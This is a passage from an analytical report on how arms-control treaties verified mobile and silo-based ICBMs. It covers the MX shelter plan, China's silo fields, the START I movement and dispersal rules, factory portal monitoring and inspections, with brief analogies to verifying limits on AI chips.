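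The Pentagon wanted the extras as a precedent for checking any similar system the Soviets might build. GAO's conclusion is convincing for American missiles, which were difficult to build in secret in a country with an open press and an inquisitive Congress, but less convincing for Soviet ones. An American analyst might well have thought it worth the money to see inside 4,600 closed Soviet shelters. According to Soule and Davison, the Carter administration apparently did not consider the single entry route sufficient by itself. It preferred horizontal shelters partly because satellites might have had trouble seeing to the bottom of vertical ones.

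None of these measures could reveal missiles that had never entered the system. A country could make extra missiles and mobile launchers at a distant factory and store them in a warehouse. Soule and Davison thought the best remedy was to regulate production in a way the other side could verify, but they expected the Soviets to resist such intrusive monitoring.

The empty shelters made a hidden stock of missiles more dangerous. OTA pointed out that a country with this system would already have the shelters, roads, crews and communications for many more missiles than it had declared. It could quickly install stored missiles after leaving a treaty, or try to install them secretly while still a member. Empty data halls might provide similar spare capacity under a limit on AI chips.

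### Whether a shelter was a launcher

The Soviets' more basic objection was that the shelters were new fixed ICBM launchers, which SALT II, like the silo freeze before it, banned. In their view, the United States was proposing to add 4,600 launchers to a force of 1,054.

American officials answered that the launcher was the equipment that held, raised and fired the missile. There would be only 200 sets of this equipment, each traveling with its missile, and a shelter without one could not launch anything. The officials therefore counted 200 mobile launchers and 4,600 protective buildings, and the treaty did not limit such buildings.

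The American reading matched how the MX would work, but the Soviet objection was also reasonable. If a government could build a hole, leave it empty and say it wasn't a launcher, counting holes in photographs would no longer give the number of launchers. The objection was strongest for vertical shelters, which closely resemble silos. Soule and Davison cited testimony that the Soviets had called vertical shelters new fixed launchers but might accept horizontal shelters with a vehicle that raised and fired the missile.

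That report helps explain why a design change in April 1980 was awkward. The Pentagon had originally planned a single vehicle that would carry, raise and launch the missile without help from the shelter. It replaced this with a separate truck and launcher. The launcher would roll partly out of the shelter, tilt the missile upright and eject it with gas, while the shelter physically supported the launcher. GAO described the change as a refinement, and the launcher still held the firing equipment. But the shelter now had a role in the launch, which made it a little harder to argue that it only housed the missile.

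### The MX ends up in silos

Reagan canceled the shelter plan on October 2, 1981, before the Air Force had built any of the 4,600 shelters. He said the Soviets could add missiles as quickly and cheaply as the United States could add shelters, which contradicted the Pentagon's earlier claim. The figures from OTA and the Congressional Budget Office show that a determined Soviet buildup would have been very expensive to match, but they do not prove Reagan right because they cover only the American cost.

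The plan also had strong opponents in Nevada and Utah, including the leadership of the Mormon Church. OTA had warned that construction in such a dry region could ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland. The deployment region would have been about the size of Pennsylvania, though fences and roads would have covered only a small part of it.

In November 1982 the Reagan administration proposed almost the reverse, a plan called closely spaced basing or "Dense Pack." It would have put 100 missiles in 100 extremely strong silos about 1,800 feet apart, in a narrow strip near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The Soviets would know the locations, so the designers relied on fratricide, the tendency of one nuclear explosion to destroy or deflect other warheads arriving soon afterward. Critics doubted that the silos could be made strong enough and thought the Soviets might be able to time their attack to avoid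 fratricide. That December, Congress refused to fund production of the missile.

Reagan then appointed a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small mobile missile with one warhead. The commission accepted that the silos were becoming vulnerable but argued that this mattered less than people had thought, because the Soviets would find it very hard to destroy the silos, bombers and submarines together. The small missile would give an attacker less reason to strike, because destroying each one would eliminate only one warhead.

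Congress limited the number of MX missiles in silos to 50 in 1985, and the Air Force installed them in Wyoming between 1986 and 1988. The MX therefore went into the vulnerable silos that its new basing was supposed to avoid. Each missile carried ten warheads, which made it an even more attractive target than the missiles it replaced.

The administration also wanted to put another 50 missiles on trains. Each of 25 trains would have carried two missiles and normally stayed at an Air Force base. In a crisis, the trains would have spread out over the national railroad network, where an attacker would have had to search thousands of miles of track to find them. The plan depended on the trains getting enough warning to leave their bases before an attack. President George H. W. Bush ended the program in September 1991, as relations with the Soviet Union improved.

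By then the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I, which barred moving canistered missiles from one vertical hole to another. This ruled out shuffling missiles among the shelters that most resembled silos.

### China's silo fields

China never joined START I. In June 2021, researchers led by Jeffrey Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies announced that satellite pictures showed about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu. Other analysts soon found two more silo fields, near Hami in Xinjiang and near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. Together the three fields have roughly 320 silos. Before that, China had kept only about 20 large liquid-fueled ICBMs in silos.

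The fields looked somewhat like the MX plan. The silos stood in a grid, about three kilometers apart, so one warhead could not easily destroy two of them. Lewis suggested that China might be planning a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos. China traditionally had a small nuclear force and worried that it might not survive an American attack. Building extra silos was a cheaper way to complicate such an attack than filling every silo with a new missile. Even if only 30 silos had missiles, an attacker who didn't know which ones would need 320 warheads to hit every silo once and 640 to hit each twice.

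Later evidence makes a shell game with a handful of missiles unlikely. The Pentagon's 2023 annual report on China's military said China had probably loaded missiles into at least some of the silos. The report published in December 2025 put the number at more than 100 solid-fueled ICBMs across the three fields, a large force by China's past standards. Many analysts now see the fields mainly as part of a real expansion of China's ICBM force, which may also let China launch quickly if it detects an incoming attack.

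The estimate does not show what the other 200 or so silos are for. China may fill them gradually or leave some empty as extra targets for an attacker. A static mix of full and empty silos would provide much of the MX plan's benefit without regularly moving missiles. It would lack the MX plan's assembly area, controlled roads and open roofs, because China has not agreed to let anyone count its missiles. Planners in Washington have to choose between assuming the little over 100 missiles they think are there and the roughly 320 the silos could hold.

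## START I's declared areas and movement rules for mobile missiles

After the silo freeze and the MX plan, the United States and the Soviet Union still had no agreed rules for missiles on trucks and trains until START I set them in 1991. Before then, the two governments had twice discussed banning mobile missiles to avoid the problem of counting them.

### Attempts to ban mobile missiles

The American statement of 1972 against mobile launchers was not binding, so negotiators returned to the subject in SALT II. On June 18, 1979, Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty and a protocol in which both sides promised not to deploy mobile ICBM launchers or flight-test ICBMs from them through the end of 1981. Under an agreed statement in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), mobile launchers would then count toward the treaty's overall ceiling unless the two sides agreed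 to continue the ban. That ceiling, which covered missile launchers and heavy bombers, was due to fall from 2,400 to 2,250.

The temporary ban did little to constrain either side. It would have ended years before the MX, which American officials classed as mobile, was ready. The Soviets separately promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy their mobile missile, the SS-16. Neither the ban nor this promise became legally binding, because the United States never ratified the treaty.

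By 1985 the Soviets were deploying a different missile, the SS-25, which had one warhead and traveled on a heavy truck. That autumn, at the Geneva arms talks, the Reagan administration proposed a permanent ban on mobile ICBMs. Its officials argued that nobody could reliably verify a limit on missiles that moved around the Soviet Union. They also thought mobile missiles favored the Soviets, who had more empty land and did not need the consent of people like the ranchers of Nevada and Utah.

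The proposal conflicted with American plans. The Air Force was developing the small mobile missile that the Scowcroft commission had recommended, and the administration soon decided to put MX missiles on trains as well. The Soviets also had little reason to accept the ban, since they would have scrapped missiles already in service while the Americans gave up missiles they had not yet built. In 1987 the Soviets began deploying the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile, on trains.

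The Bush administration dropped the proposal in September 1989, around the time Secretary of State James Baker met his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Wyoming. It did so on the condition that Congress pay for American mobile missiles. The administration seems to have changed its position mainly because it wanted such missiles itself. Verification also looked more feasible than in 1985, because the Soviets had since accepted American inspectors at the gates of a missile factory under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

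START I therefore permitted mobile ICBMs, with a few exceptions. Neither side could put heavy ICBMs such as the SS-18 on mobile launchers. In general, neither could use a mobile launcher for a type of missile it had not declared as mobile. In September 1991, two months after signing the treaty, Bush canceled the American mobile programs. The United States never deployed a mobile ICBM, so in practice the rules restricted only the Soviet Union and the countries that inherited its launchers. American negotiators did not know this would happen, so they had reason to avoid rules they would not want to follow themselves.

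### Restricted areas and deployment areas

Article VI of START I governed where mobile launchers could be. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the article was necessary because mobility made it difficult to verify how many launchers each side had deployed. Under the treaty, a launcher was deployed if it contained a missile or if the two sides had agreed to treat it as containing one.

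Article VI of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the U.S. State Department, assigned every truck-mounted missile launcher to a restricted area. Each restricted area covered at most 5 square km and held at most ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. One or more restricted areas and a shared maintenance site made up a base. Each base lay inside a deployment area of at most 125,000 square km, about the size of Mississippi. Restricted areas could not overlap one another, and neither could deployment areas. A deployment area could contain only one base. Neither side had planned to put two in one area, and the rule avoided arguments about which base a launcher belonged to.

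The largest deployment area was therefore 25,000 times the size of the largest restricted area (125,000 ÷ 5). Even if a base had five restricted areas, its deployment area could be 5,000 times their combined size. The other side could easily count launchers inside the restricted areas because those areas were so small, but it would have had trouble finding launchers that were out in the deployment area.

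The difference in size could matter a great deal to an attacker. Suppose again that one warhead destroys every truck within 3 km. A warhead landing in the middle of a compact restricted area would destroy all ten launchers, a far better exchange for the attacker than using two warheads on one silo. Each warhead covers about 28 square km, so covering a whole deployment area would take about 4,400 warheads, and START I allowed each side only 4,900 on all its ballistic missiles. The real number would have been smaller because an attacker could ignore lakes and thick forest, where trucks cannot drive.

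Only launchers that had set out well before an attack would have had this much protection. Launchers that left on 30 minutes' warning could have reached only about 1 percent of the deployment area. Covering that 1 percent would have taken about 45 warheads, which would have destroyed all ten launchers that had set out from the same place. Launchers would have needed about five hours to spread across the whole area from a base at its center. It therefore mattered that Article VI did not limit how many road-mobile launchers could be out at once.

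The same geography reduced the land that the other side had to photograph. The ceiling of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles would have allowed at most 1,100 launchers for single-warhead missiles like the SS-25. Those launchers would have fit in as few as 110 restricted areas, which would have covered at most 550 square km. A satellite could have photographed all of that land in clear weather, but it would have seen only launchers that were inside the areas and not under a roof.

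Article VI also barred the shelters in each restricted area from having room, in total, for more launchers than the state had declared for that area. A state that declared nine launchers, the number in a Soviet regiment, could not build a tenth garage. This prohibited the surplus shelters on which the MX plan had depended, which OTA had worried could hold undeclared missiles.

Each government gave the other the coordinates of its bases and diagrams of the sites. The Soviets wanted to keep these from the public, so the two sides put them in a separate secret agreement, although the United States normally did not classify such information about its own sites. The public could read how many launchers each base had but not exactly where they were.

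Article VI did not limit how many restricted areas or deployment areas a state could declare. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, a state had to notify the other side at least 30 days before the first launcher appeared at a new site. On this point, START I was looser than the silo freeze, which had banned new sites.

Another article required each side to keep its strategic weapons within its national territory. American missile submarines had operated from Holy Loch in Scotland for almost thirty years. The United States did not regard this as basing, but Baker promised in a letter that the submarines would leave within five months after the treaty took effect.

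### Rail garrisons

Missiles on trains were based in rail garrisons instead of restricted areas, and each side could have at most seven garrisons. All track inside a garrison had to be within 20 km of each entrance, measured along the rails. A garrison could have at most two entrances, each with no more than two sets of tracks. A departing train would therefore have had to use one of at most four tracks, which presumably made departures easier to monitor.

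A garrison could have up to five parking sites, but no more parking sites or sheds than trains declared there. A state could therefore base at most 35 trains (7 garrisons × 5). Soviet missile trains had three launchers each, and each SS-24 had ten warheads, so 35 trains would have carried 1,050 warheads. Under the ceiling of 1,100 warheads on all mobile missiles, that would have left room for only 50 SS-25s.

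From above, a missile train might look like an ordinary freight train. The treaty therefore required all trains carrying the same type of missile to have the same number of launchers and supporting railcars, which made them easier to identify. A train could change its configuration while away from its garrison, but the owner had to report afterward when and where along the route it had done so.

Missile trains had no deployment area, so on a routine trip they could go anywhere the tracks went. According to the American analysis, this is why a separate limit allowed no more than half of a state's rail-mobile launchers to be out on routine trips at any one time. Trucks needed no such limit because they had to stay inside their deployment areas.

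### How launchers could move

START I required each side to tell the other whenever a mobile missile moved by train, but not when one made an ordinary trip by truck. Accounts of the treaty sometimes suggest that every move had to be reported. The treaty distinguished several kinds of movement, each with its own limits, and the definitions appear in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*.

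| Movement | Purpose | Limits | Notice to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement by road | Round trip for training, maintenance or testing | Inside the deployment area, with any number of launchers out | None |
| Routine movement by rail | The same | No more than half the rail launchers out, with no limit on where they went | At least 24 hours before departure and within 24 hours after return |
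| Relocation | One-way move to a declared site | 25 days, with no more than 15% of road launchers or 20% of rail launchers (or five, if greater) | At least 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours after arrival |
| Exercise dispersal | Practice in leaving bases | 30 days, at most twice in two calendar years, with trucks staying inside the deployment area | Within 18 hours after the start and 8 hours after the end |
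| Operational dispersal | Protecting forces in a crisis | None | Within 18 hours after the start, and again at the end |

Of these kinds of movement, only routine movement by road needed no notice. A Soviet crew could drive an SS-25 to a forest 150 km away, stay for a week and come back without anyone telling Washington. If every trip had required notice, the Americans could have worked out how many launchers were at their bases on a given day, which would be useful to an attacker. A round trip had to end at the restricted area where it began, and the only other declared site the launcher could visit on the way was its own base's maintenance site.

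A missile truck could leave its deployment area only for a relocation or an operational dispersal, which made the area's boundary useful for verification. An analyst who saw a truck inside the area learned little, since it was probably there legally. If he saw one outside, and the Soviets had announced neither a relocation nor an operational dispersal, he had found a violation. Finding one such truck was enough, without counting launchers across the rest of the Soviet Union. Even ten deployment areas of the largest size would have covered less than 6 percent of Soviet territory.

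The treaty also restricted where parts could be kept, allowing the solid-fuel motors for the first stages of mobile missiles only at certain declared sites. According to the American analysis, a single motor in the wrong place would have been a violation.

The boundary could not stop a state from hiding extra launchers inside its deployment areas, where they would look like legal ones. To detect them, the other side needed a way to know the total, which START I provided through monitoring at missile factories, serial numbers and inspections.

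### Relocation

Relocation allowed a state to move launchers permanently, for example from one base to another or to a factory for repair. At any one time, it could have 15 percent of its road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, outside restricted areas for this purpose. A state with 300 launchers could relocate 45 at once, and the allowance of five only helped states with 33 or fewer. The American analysis does not explain why the limit was 15 percent, but any limit would have stopped a state from explaining a large movement of launchers as a transfer between bases. The 25 days allowed for a relocation were generous, since a truck driving 400 km a day could have gone 10,000 km in that time, about the width of the Soviet Union.

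At least 24 hours before departure, the owner had to report the number of launchers, their origin and destination, and the date. If the date slipped by more than four days, it had to send a new notice. Within 48 hours after the launchers arrived, it had to report the serial numbers of their missiles. For any part of a road journey outside the deployment area, it also had to give at least one position for every four days of the trip.

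These positions arrived too late to help anyone attack the truck, since a position from the first days of a 25-day journey could be more than three weeks old when the other side received it. But they let the other side check whether a truck in an old satellite photograph was the one the owner had reported. The advance notice was more revealing, because an attacker who knew the origin, destination and date could guess the likely roads. The owner accepted this risk for only a small part of its force.

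The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the two governments had set up in their capitals under a 1987 agreement. The receiving center had to acknowledge each message within an hour. The protocol listed 17 kinds of notice about movement, including notices for trains, bombers and spare missiles.

### Spare missiles and launchers

The treaty also required spare missiles and empty launchers to be at declared sites, such as factories, depots, repair plants and test ranges, or in transit between permitted places. Each trip could last no more than 30 days, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end. The report gave the serial number of each spare missile for a mobile launcher.

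American negotiators worried that spare missiles would let a state reload its launchers quickly after firing them. START I banned rapid reload of mobile launchers, which it defined as reloading in less than four hours. To make the ban harder to break, the two sides agreed that depots for a given type of missile generally had to be at least 100 km from any deployment area for that type, with exceptions for two existing Soviet depots. A truck traveling at 40 km an hour would take two and a half hours to cover that distance, and loading would take additional time.

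Each base's maintenance site could have only two spare missiles and two spare launchers of each type, and crews had to store the missiles separately from the launchers. This left enough spares for repairs but not enough to arm many extra launchers at short notice.

### Concealment in the field

START I repeated the earlier promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and not to use concealment that impeded verification. However, Article IX exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and shelters that protected weapons from the weather. A crew on a routine trip could therefore park under trees, put camouflage nets over the truck and change position after dark.

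Mobile launchers needed the exception to survive. A truck that had to stay visible to satellites would not have been much safer than a silo, especially if the other side could send new pictures to its missile crews within minutes. In effect, each government agreed to show its launchers at base on request and was allowed to hide them in the field. The exception did not permit jamming or blinding satellites. The treaty also explicitly banned hiding missiles or mobile launchers during tests at test ranges, because the other side needed to learn which missile went with which launcher.

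START I's clause on weather shelters also settled the old argument about the roofs over Minuteman silos by allowing such shelters, which SALT II had restricted. Verification now depended less on an uninterrupted view from above, since inspectors could visit the sites.

However, the exception made cheating easier inside the deployment areas. An illegal launcher under a net in a forest would have been as hard to find as a legal one, and a single area could be as large as Mississippi. But a cheater would still have needed a place to repair the launcher, a crew to guard it for years, and a missile that had not come through a monitored factory. Concealment in the field therefore helped a cheater less than it seems to, provided that the other side trusted its count of missiles leaving the factories.

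### Exercises

Crews had to practice leaving their bases together, and Article XIII allowed them to do so in exercise dispersals. For trucks, these exercises changed little about where launchers could go or how many could leave at once, because launchers still had to stay inside the deployment area and the treaty already allowed any number to be out on routine trips. For trains, an exercise lifted both the limit on relocations and the rule that no more than half the launchers could be out at any time.

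During an exercise involving road-mobile or rail-mobile missiles, the other side could not choose the participating bases for its regular inspections or ask to see their launchers in the open. A state could hold no more than two exercises in any two calendar years, each lasting up to 30 days. Exercises could close a base to these checks for at most 60 days in two years, or about 8 percent of the time.

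Article XIII forbade dispersals from a base that the other side had already chosen for inspection, so a state could not start an exercise just as inspectors were about to arrive. It also banned exercises during the first round of inspections, due to run from 45 to 165 days after the treaty took effect, and at any new base until inspectors had had a chance to visit. The inspecting side would thus have a baseline count before the launchers dispersed.

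The owner had to report the end of the exercise within eight hours and say how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area or garrison. If a launcher had broken down in the forest, the owner could take inspectors to it or report where it was and why. The other side could then inspect some of the bases to check that the launchers there plus those reported absent did not exceed the declared number.

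### Dispersal in a crisis

Article XIV allowed operational dispersals of mobile missiles, missile submarines and bombers. It did not limit how many dispersals a state could hold, how long they lasted or how many weapons they included. During a dispersal, missile trucks could leave their deployment areas and go anywhere in the country. All of the state's strategic weapons counted as part of the dispersal, even those that had not moved.

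The dispersing state could also suspend most of the treaty's verification. It could refuse all inspections and requests to display launchers, and stop sending notices except those for missile test launches, which a 1988 agreement required. It could also stop destroying the weapons that the treaty obliged it to eliminate. The article did not mention the permanent monitors at missile factories, so they could apparently have stayed. Satellite monitoring could also continue.

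A state that dispersed its missiles had to announce the dispersal and give its reasons within 18 hours after it began. Peacetime rail trips and relocations required advance notice, but a government that feared an attack would not have agreed to warn the attacker a day before moving its missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so 18 hours gave the launchers time to scatter. The statement of reasons gave the other government a chance to learn, before it reacted, that the dispersal was a precaution.

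One might object that Article XIV made the rest of the rules worthless, because a state could escape them whenever it chose. It had to state its reasons, but the treaty set no standard for which reasons were sufficient. A government could have claimed a crisis, shut out inspectors for a year and used the time to spread extra launchers around the country. The limits on numbers would still have applied, but the other side could not have checked them properly.

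The objection is correct about the treaty's text, but a dispersal would have been poor cover for cheating. Hundreds of missile trucks leaving their bases would have alarmed the other side, which would probably have put its own forces on alert and watched much more closely. Confining missiles to known areas even when their owner expected an attack would have been worse, because the owner would have had to choose between obeying START I and protecting its weapons. It would very likely have broken the treaty in the first serious crisis, when both governments most needed to keep some rules in place. An agreement to keep AI chips at declared sites would face the same difficulty if an owner thought that someone was about to strike its data centers.

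When the dispersal ended, START I required every truck to be back in its deployment area or on a declared relocation, and every train to be in its garrison or on a permitted trip. Within three days, the dispersing state had to provide either a complete new set of data on its forces or all the notices it had withheld. Inspections could resume after four days. In the following month, the other side could make two requests to see launchers or bombers in the open, beyond its usual yearly quota.

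These safeguards took effect only after the state declared the dispersal over, and nothing in Article XIV obliged it to make that declaration. The other side could respond to a very long dispersal by dispersing its own forces and suspending its own obligations in the same way. If it decided that the situation had jeopardized its supreme interests, it could withdraw from START I on six months' notice.

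## How START I counted mobile missiles, and how well it worked

START I required each mobile missile to be tracked from the factory to its destruction, because an undeclared missile truck in the field could be mistaken for a legal one. American officials later called this "cradle-to-grave" monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

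### The factory gate

The *START Treaty*, as published by the U.S. State Department, counted a mobile missile from the time it first left the plant that made it. American monitors watched the exit of the SS-25 plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, day and night. The superpowers had first tried this practice, called portal monitoring, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a mobile missile's first stage had to leave through a single gate equipped with scales and measuring devices. The monitors could measure any vehicle that came out and look inside the large ones, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the post. They also measured each missile's canister, the sealed tube in which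 it traveled, and recorded the missile's serial number.

The monitors could concentrate on large vehicles because the first stage of a solid-fuel missile is essentially one long casting of fuel, which nobody could cut up, drive out in ordinary vans and reassemble. START I also barred these plants from shipping finished first-stage motors separately.

Before portal monitoring, the United States estimated Soviet missile production from satellite images. The satellites were not always overhead, and when a plant was busy, analysts had trouble telling which trucks carried missiles. The monitors replaced these estimates with an exact count of the missiles leaving the plant.

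Under START I, the monitors at Votkinsk could not X-ray the canisters, although the 1987 treaty had allowed it. Instead, START I counted each canister that left the plant as containing a missile until crews launched the missile or removed it for destruction. The Soviets therefore could not reduce their total by saying that a canister was empty.

The Soviets would not accept foreign monitors at their factory gate unless the Americans did the same. The United States had no mobile ICBMs, so it declared the MX a mobile type and designated a final assembly area at the plant in Promontory, Utah, that made the missile's first stage. The Russians never set up a post there, and their right to one ended in April 2001, a year after the Americans reported that MX production had stopped. A second American post, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers had assembled the SS-24, operated only from January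 to May 1995. For most of the treaty's life, Votkinsk was the only plant with START monitors.

### Serial numbers and the data base

The portal count covered only missiles that left while monitors were present, and the Americans were not sure how many mobile missiles already existed when the treaty took effect. To set a starting count, each side had 30 days from then to list the location and serial number (the treaty's term was "unique identifier") of every mobile missile it had.

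These entries went into a shared database. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, each side had to supply a complete new set of data every six months and report most individual changes within five days. If a missile was lost in an accident or damaged beyond repair, the owner had to report the circumstances. This made it harder to falsely declare a missile lost or destroyed and secretly keep it.

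Suppose the Soviets had built an extra missile and given it a legal missile's serial number. If an inspector read that number at one base while the database listed it at another, the Americans would have had evidence of a violation. To avoid that risk, the Soviets would have had to keep the extra missile away from every declared site, including the garages and repair shops it needed.

The database could not reveal missiles that the Soviets had hidden before the count began and never brought to a declared site. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the system would not have stopped a determined effort to hide some extra missiles, but would have made hiding them more complicated and riskier. Hidden missiles would also have become less useful over time, since they would age without proper maintenance.

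### Launchers in the open

Under the treaty's provisions for "cooperative measures," either side could ask the other to display launchers for its satellites. The owner had to open the roofs of the garages in the chosen restricted areas and park the launchers beside them or halfway out. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after the request.

A single request could cover restricted areas with at most 10 percent of the owner's road-mobile launchers, all at one base. In 1990 the Soviets declared 288 SS-25 launchers, so one request could have covered 28 of them, or in practice three regiments of nine launchers each. Each side could make seven requests a year, including those for missile trains and bombers, with no more than two for any one base. If the Americans had used all seven on road-mobile launchers, they could have checked the garages of about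 189, or two-thirds of the force.

The 10 percent limit also protected the owner. A government planning an attack could have used a display to keep some launchers in known positions for a few hours, but the other 90 percent would have been free to move.

Twelve hours was enough time for a truck to drive almost 500 km, so a cheater could have sent an undeclared launcher away before the roofs opened. Launchers legally out on patrol also did not have to return for the display. A display that revealed no violation therefore proved only that the garages held no more launchers than allowed. But the Americans chose when to request a display, so they could have satellites ready to watch the roads as well as the garages.

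### Inspections

START I provided for 12 kinds of on-site inspection. Many happened once, such as the checks of the first set of data at each site. Each side could also make up to 28 short-notice visits a year. Of these, 15 were for checking numbers at declared sites or looking for secret missile assembly, 10 were for counting warheads on missiles, and 3 were for sites the other side said it had closed.

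The inspectors usually confirmed what satellites and the data base already showed. Their main value was that they made it risky to keep hidden missiles among declared ones. The former Soviet states had about 70 sites open to inspection, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If the Americans had used all 15 of the first kind of visit on sites chosen at random, a given site would have had about a 21 percent chance of a visit in any year (15 ÷ 70) and a 70 percent chance over five years. A cheater who kept extra missiles at a base for a decade could hardly have expected to avoid detection.

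A cheater had a better opportunity during an exercise dispersal, because an undeclared truck could have returned to base with the others. Inspectors who came after an exercise could count the launchers and read the serial numbers. A wrong serial number would have shown that a hidden missile had replaced a legal one in the field, even though the number of trucks would have been right.

Suspect-site inspections were meant to catch secret assembly of mobile missiles or their first stages, but inspectors could conduct them only at a short list of sites in the data base, including Pavlograd after the monitors left. The Americans could ask for a special visit to an unlisted building, but the Soviets could refuse. Any secret assembly would probably have taken place in an unlisted building, so finding it would still have depended mainly on satellites and spies.

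### Destroying a missile

To remove a mobile missile from its count, a country had to destroy it under agreed procedures, and the other side could send inspectors to confirm the destruction. For missiles in silos and submarines, the country could choose its own method. The stricter rule made sense because a mobile missile that had not actually been destroyed could be driven away. Crews had to take mobile missiles, their canisters and their trucks to declared elimination sites, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*.

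After test-firing a mobile missile, crews had to destroy the empty canister, because from the outside it looked like a full one. A legally binding letter, listed in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, set out procedures for checking that these canisters were empty.

### The ceiling on spares

START I's main limits applied to deployed missiles. A state also needs spares to replace missiles that it fires in tests or takes in for repair, and those spares could have become an extra force. A state could have used them to reload launchers that had already fired, or quickly put them on spare launchers, which was known as "breakout."

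The treaty therefore allowed each side no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, of which at most 125 could be for trains. It also allowed 110 spare mobile launchers, of which at most 18 could be railcars. Breakout requires both a missile and a launcher, so the launcher limit mattered more. With the missiles of 1991, 18 railcars could have added 180 warheads and 92 trucks could have added 92. The total of 272 was about a quarter of the 1,100 warheads allowed on mobile missiles but less than 5 percent of the 6,000 allowed on all strategic weapons. The other 140 spare missiles could have served only as reloads.

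The Soviets could have almost quadrupled their stock of spare missiles without exceeding the ceiling. A correction that the parties signed in October 1992, published with the U.S. State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, gave the Soviet total as 66, including six missiles of a type built for silos. The limits were still useful because each side knew from them how bad a sudden breakout could be.

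Reloading also takes equipment, which START I limited. Each state could have only 30 vehicles that carried and loaded road-mobile missiles, and no more than two for each type of missile in a deployment area. A base with dozens of spare missiles hidden nearby would therefore have needed a long time to load them.

### The record from 1994 to 2009

START I took effect on December 5, 1994, and expired 15 years later. An American official told the Senate that by October 1998 the four former Soviet states with nuclear weapons had eliminated more than 300 ICBMs and 290 ICBM launchers under verification. They had fallen below the treaty's ceiling on missiles and bombers more than three years early, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged* (1998). Over the treaty's life, the United States conducted about 660 inspections and Russia about 480.

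The work at Votkinsk became rather dull, and one American inspector said that monitors could "have months go by without inspecting a missile." The Soviet Union had produced dozens of mobile missiles a year in the 1980s, but by about 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven. With the post's full staff of 30, that came to between four and five person-years of monitoring for each missile counted.

Neither side thought the other's record was perfect. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) included two complaints about mobile missile launchers. The first was that Russia had kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods during construction at two bases. The department judged that this had violated the treaty but considered the matter closed because the practice had stopped. The second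 was that new launchers had left their factory for test driving before Russia declared them. The United States also objected that oversized covers kept inspectors from confirming how many warheads some missiles carried.

The area rules were meant to expose violations like keeping launchers outside their restricted areas. This violation seems to have had little military importance, since the Americans knew where the launchers were.

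Russia rejected the 2005 report. Its foreign ministry said such studies listed Russia among the violators "indiscriminately and without citing any facts," according to United Press International's *Russia rejects U.S. weapons concerns* (2005). Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. Officials took complaints to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's equivalent of the commission that had handled the SALT disputes. Many of the questions it handled were small. For example, the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) include an American statement closing a query about railroad spurs missing from the diagram of a missile-train base at Bershet'.

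In 2010 the State Department concluded that Russia had complied with START I (Arms Control Association, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*), though some old disputes had outlasted the treaty. Senator John McCain thought Russia's wider record on arms control was still "a matter of significant concern," but Thielmann (2010) wrote in *New START Verification* that START I had given high confidence in compliance for 15 years.

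The record supports Thielmann, but nobody knows how well the treaty's tools would have worked against a government trying hard to cheat. They worked well with Russia, which mostly wanted to comply. It was short of money in the 1990s and was retiring old missiles faster than the treaty required, so it had little reason to hide new ones.

### Counting missiles and finding them

In early 1991, a few months before it signed START I, the United States learned how hard mobile missiles were to find. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 modified Scuds, short-range missiles of Soviet design, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. It launched most of them from trucks that hid by day, drove out to fire and left within minutes.

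The American-led coalition made about 1,500 strikes on Scud targets, including factories, fixed launch sites and suspected hiding places. Its aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. After the war, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the U.S. Air Force, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the reported launchers were probably decoys or ordinary trucks. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches but could find the target well enough to attack in only eight cases. The hunt may still have helped by forcing the Iraqi crews to spend more time hiding.

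Counting the Scuds went much better. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 of them, and in the years after the war United Nations inspectors used delivery records, Iraqi documents and the remains of destroyed missiles to account for all but two. The inspectors had years to do the work and didn't need to know where a missile had been on a particular night, whereas the pilots had needed to locate missiles within minutes.

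A serial number recorded at Votkinsk helped the Americans count missiles, as the inspectors in Iraq had done, but it did not show where a missile currently was, which the pilots had needed to know. Iraq was forced to admit inspectors after its defeat, whereas each side in START I granted access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

Counting mobile missiles without revealing their locations may also be getting harder. Satellites and drones can now watch large areas much more continuously than in 1991. If a rival could follow every truck leaving a garage, a display or a notice of movement would reveal more than its owner intended. A state worried about this would probably want fewer inspections and notices.

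### What New START changed

New START, which replaced START I, took effect on February 5, 2011. It kept the serial numbers and the shared database but dropped several tools designed for mobile missiles.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limit on warheads on mobile missiles | 1,100 | None |
| Limits on spare mobile missiles and launchers | 250 missiles and 110 launchers | None specific to mobile missiles |
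| Missile factory | Monitors at the gate | Notice 48 hours before a missile leaves |
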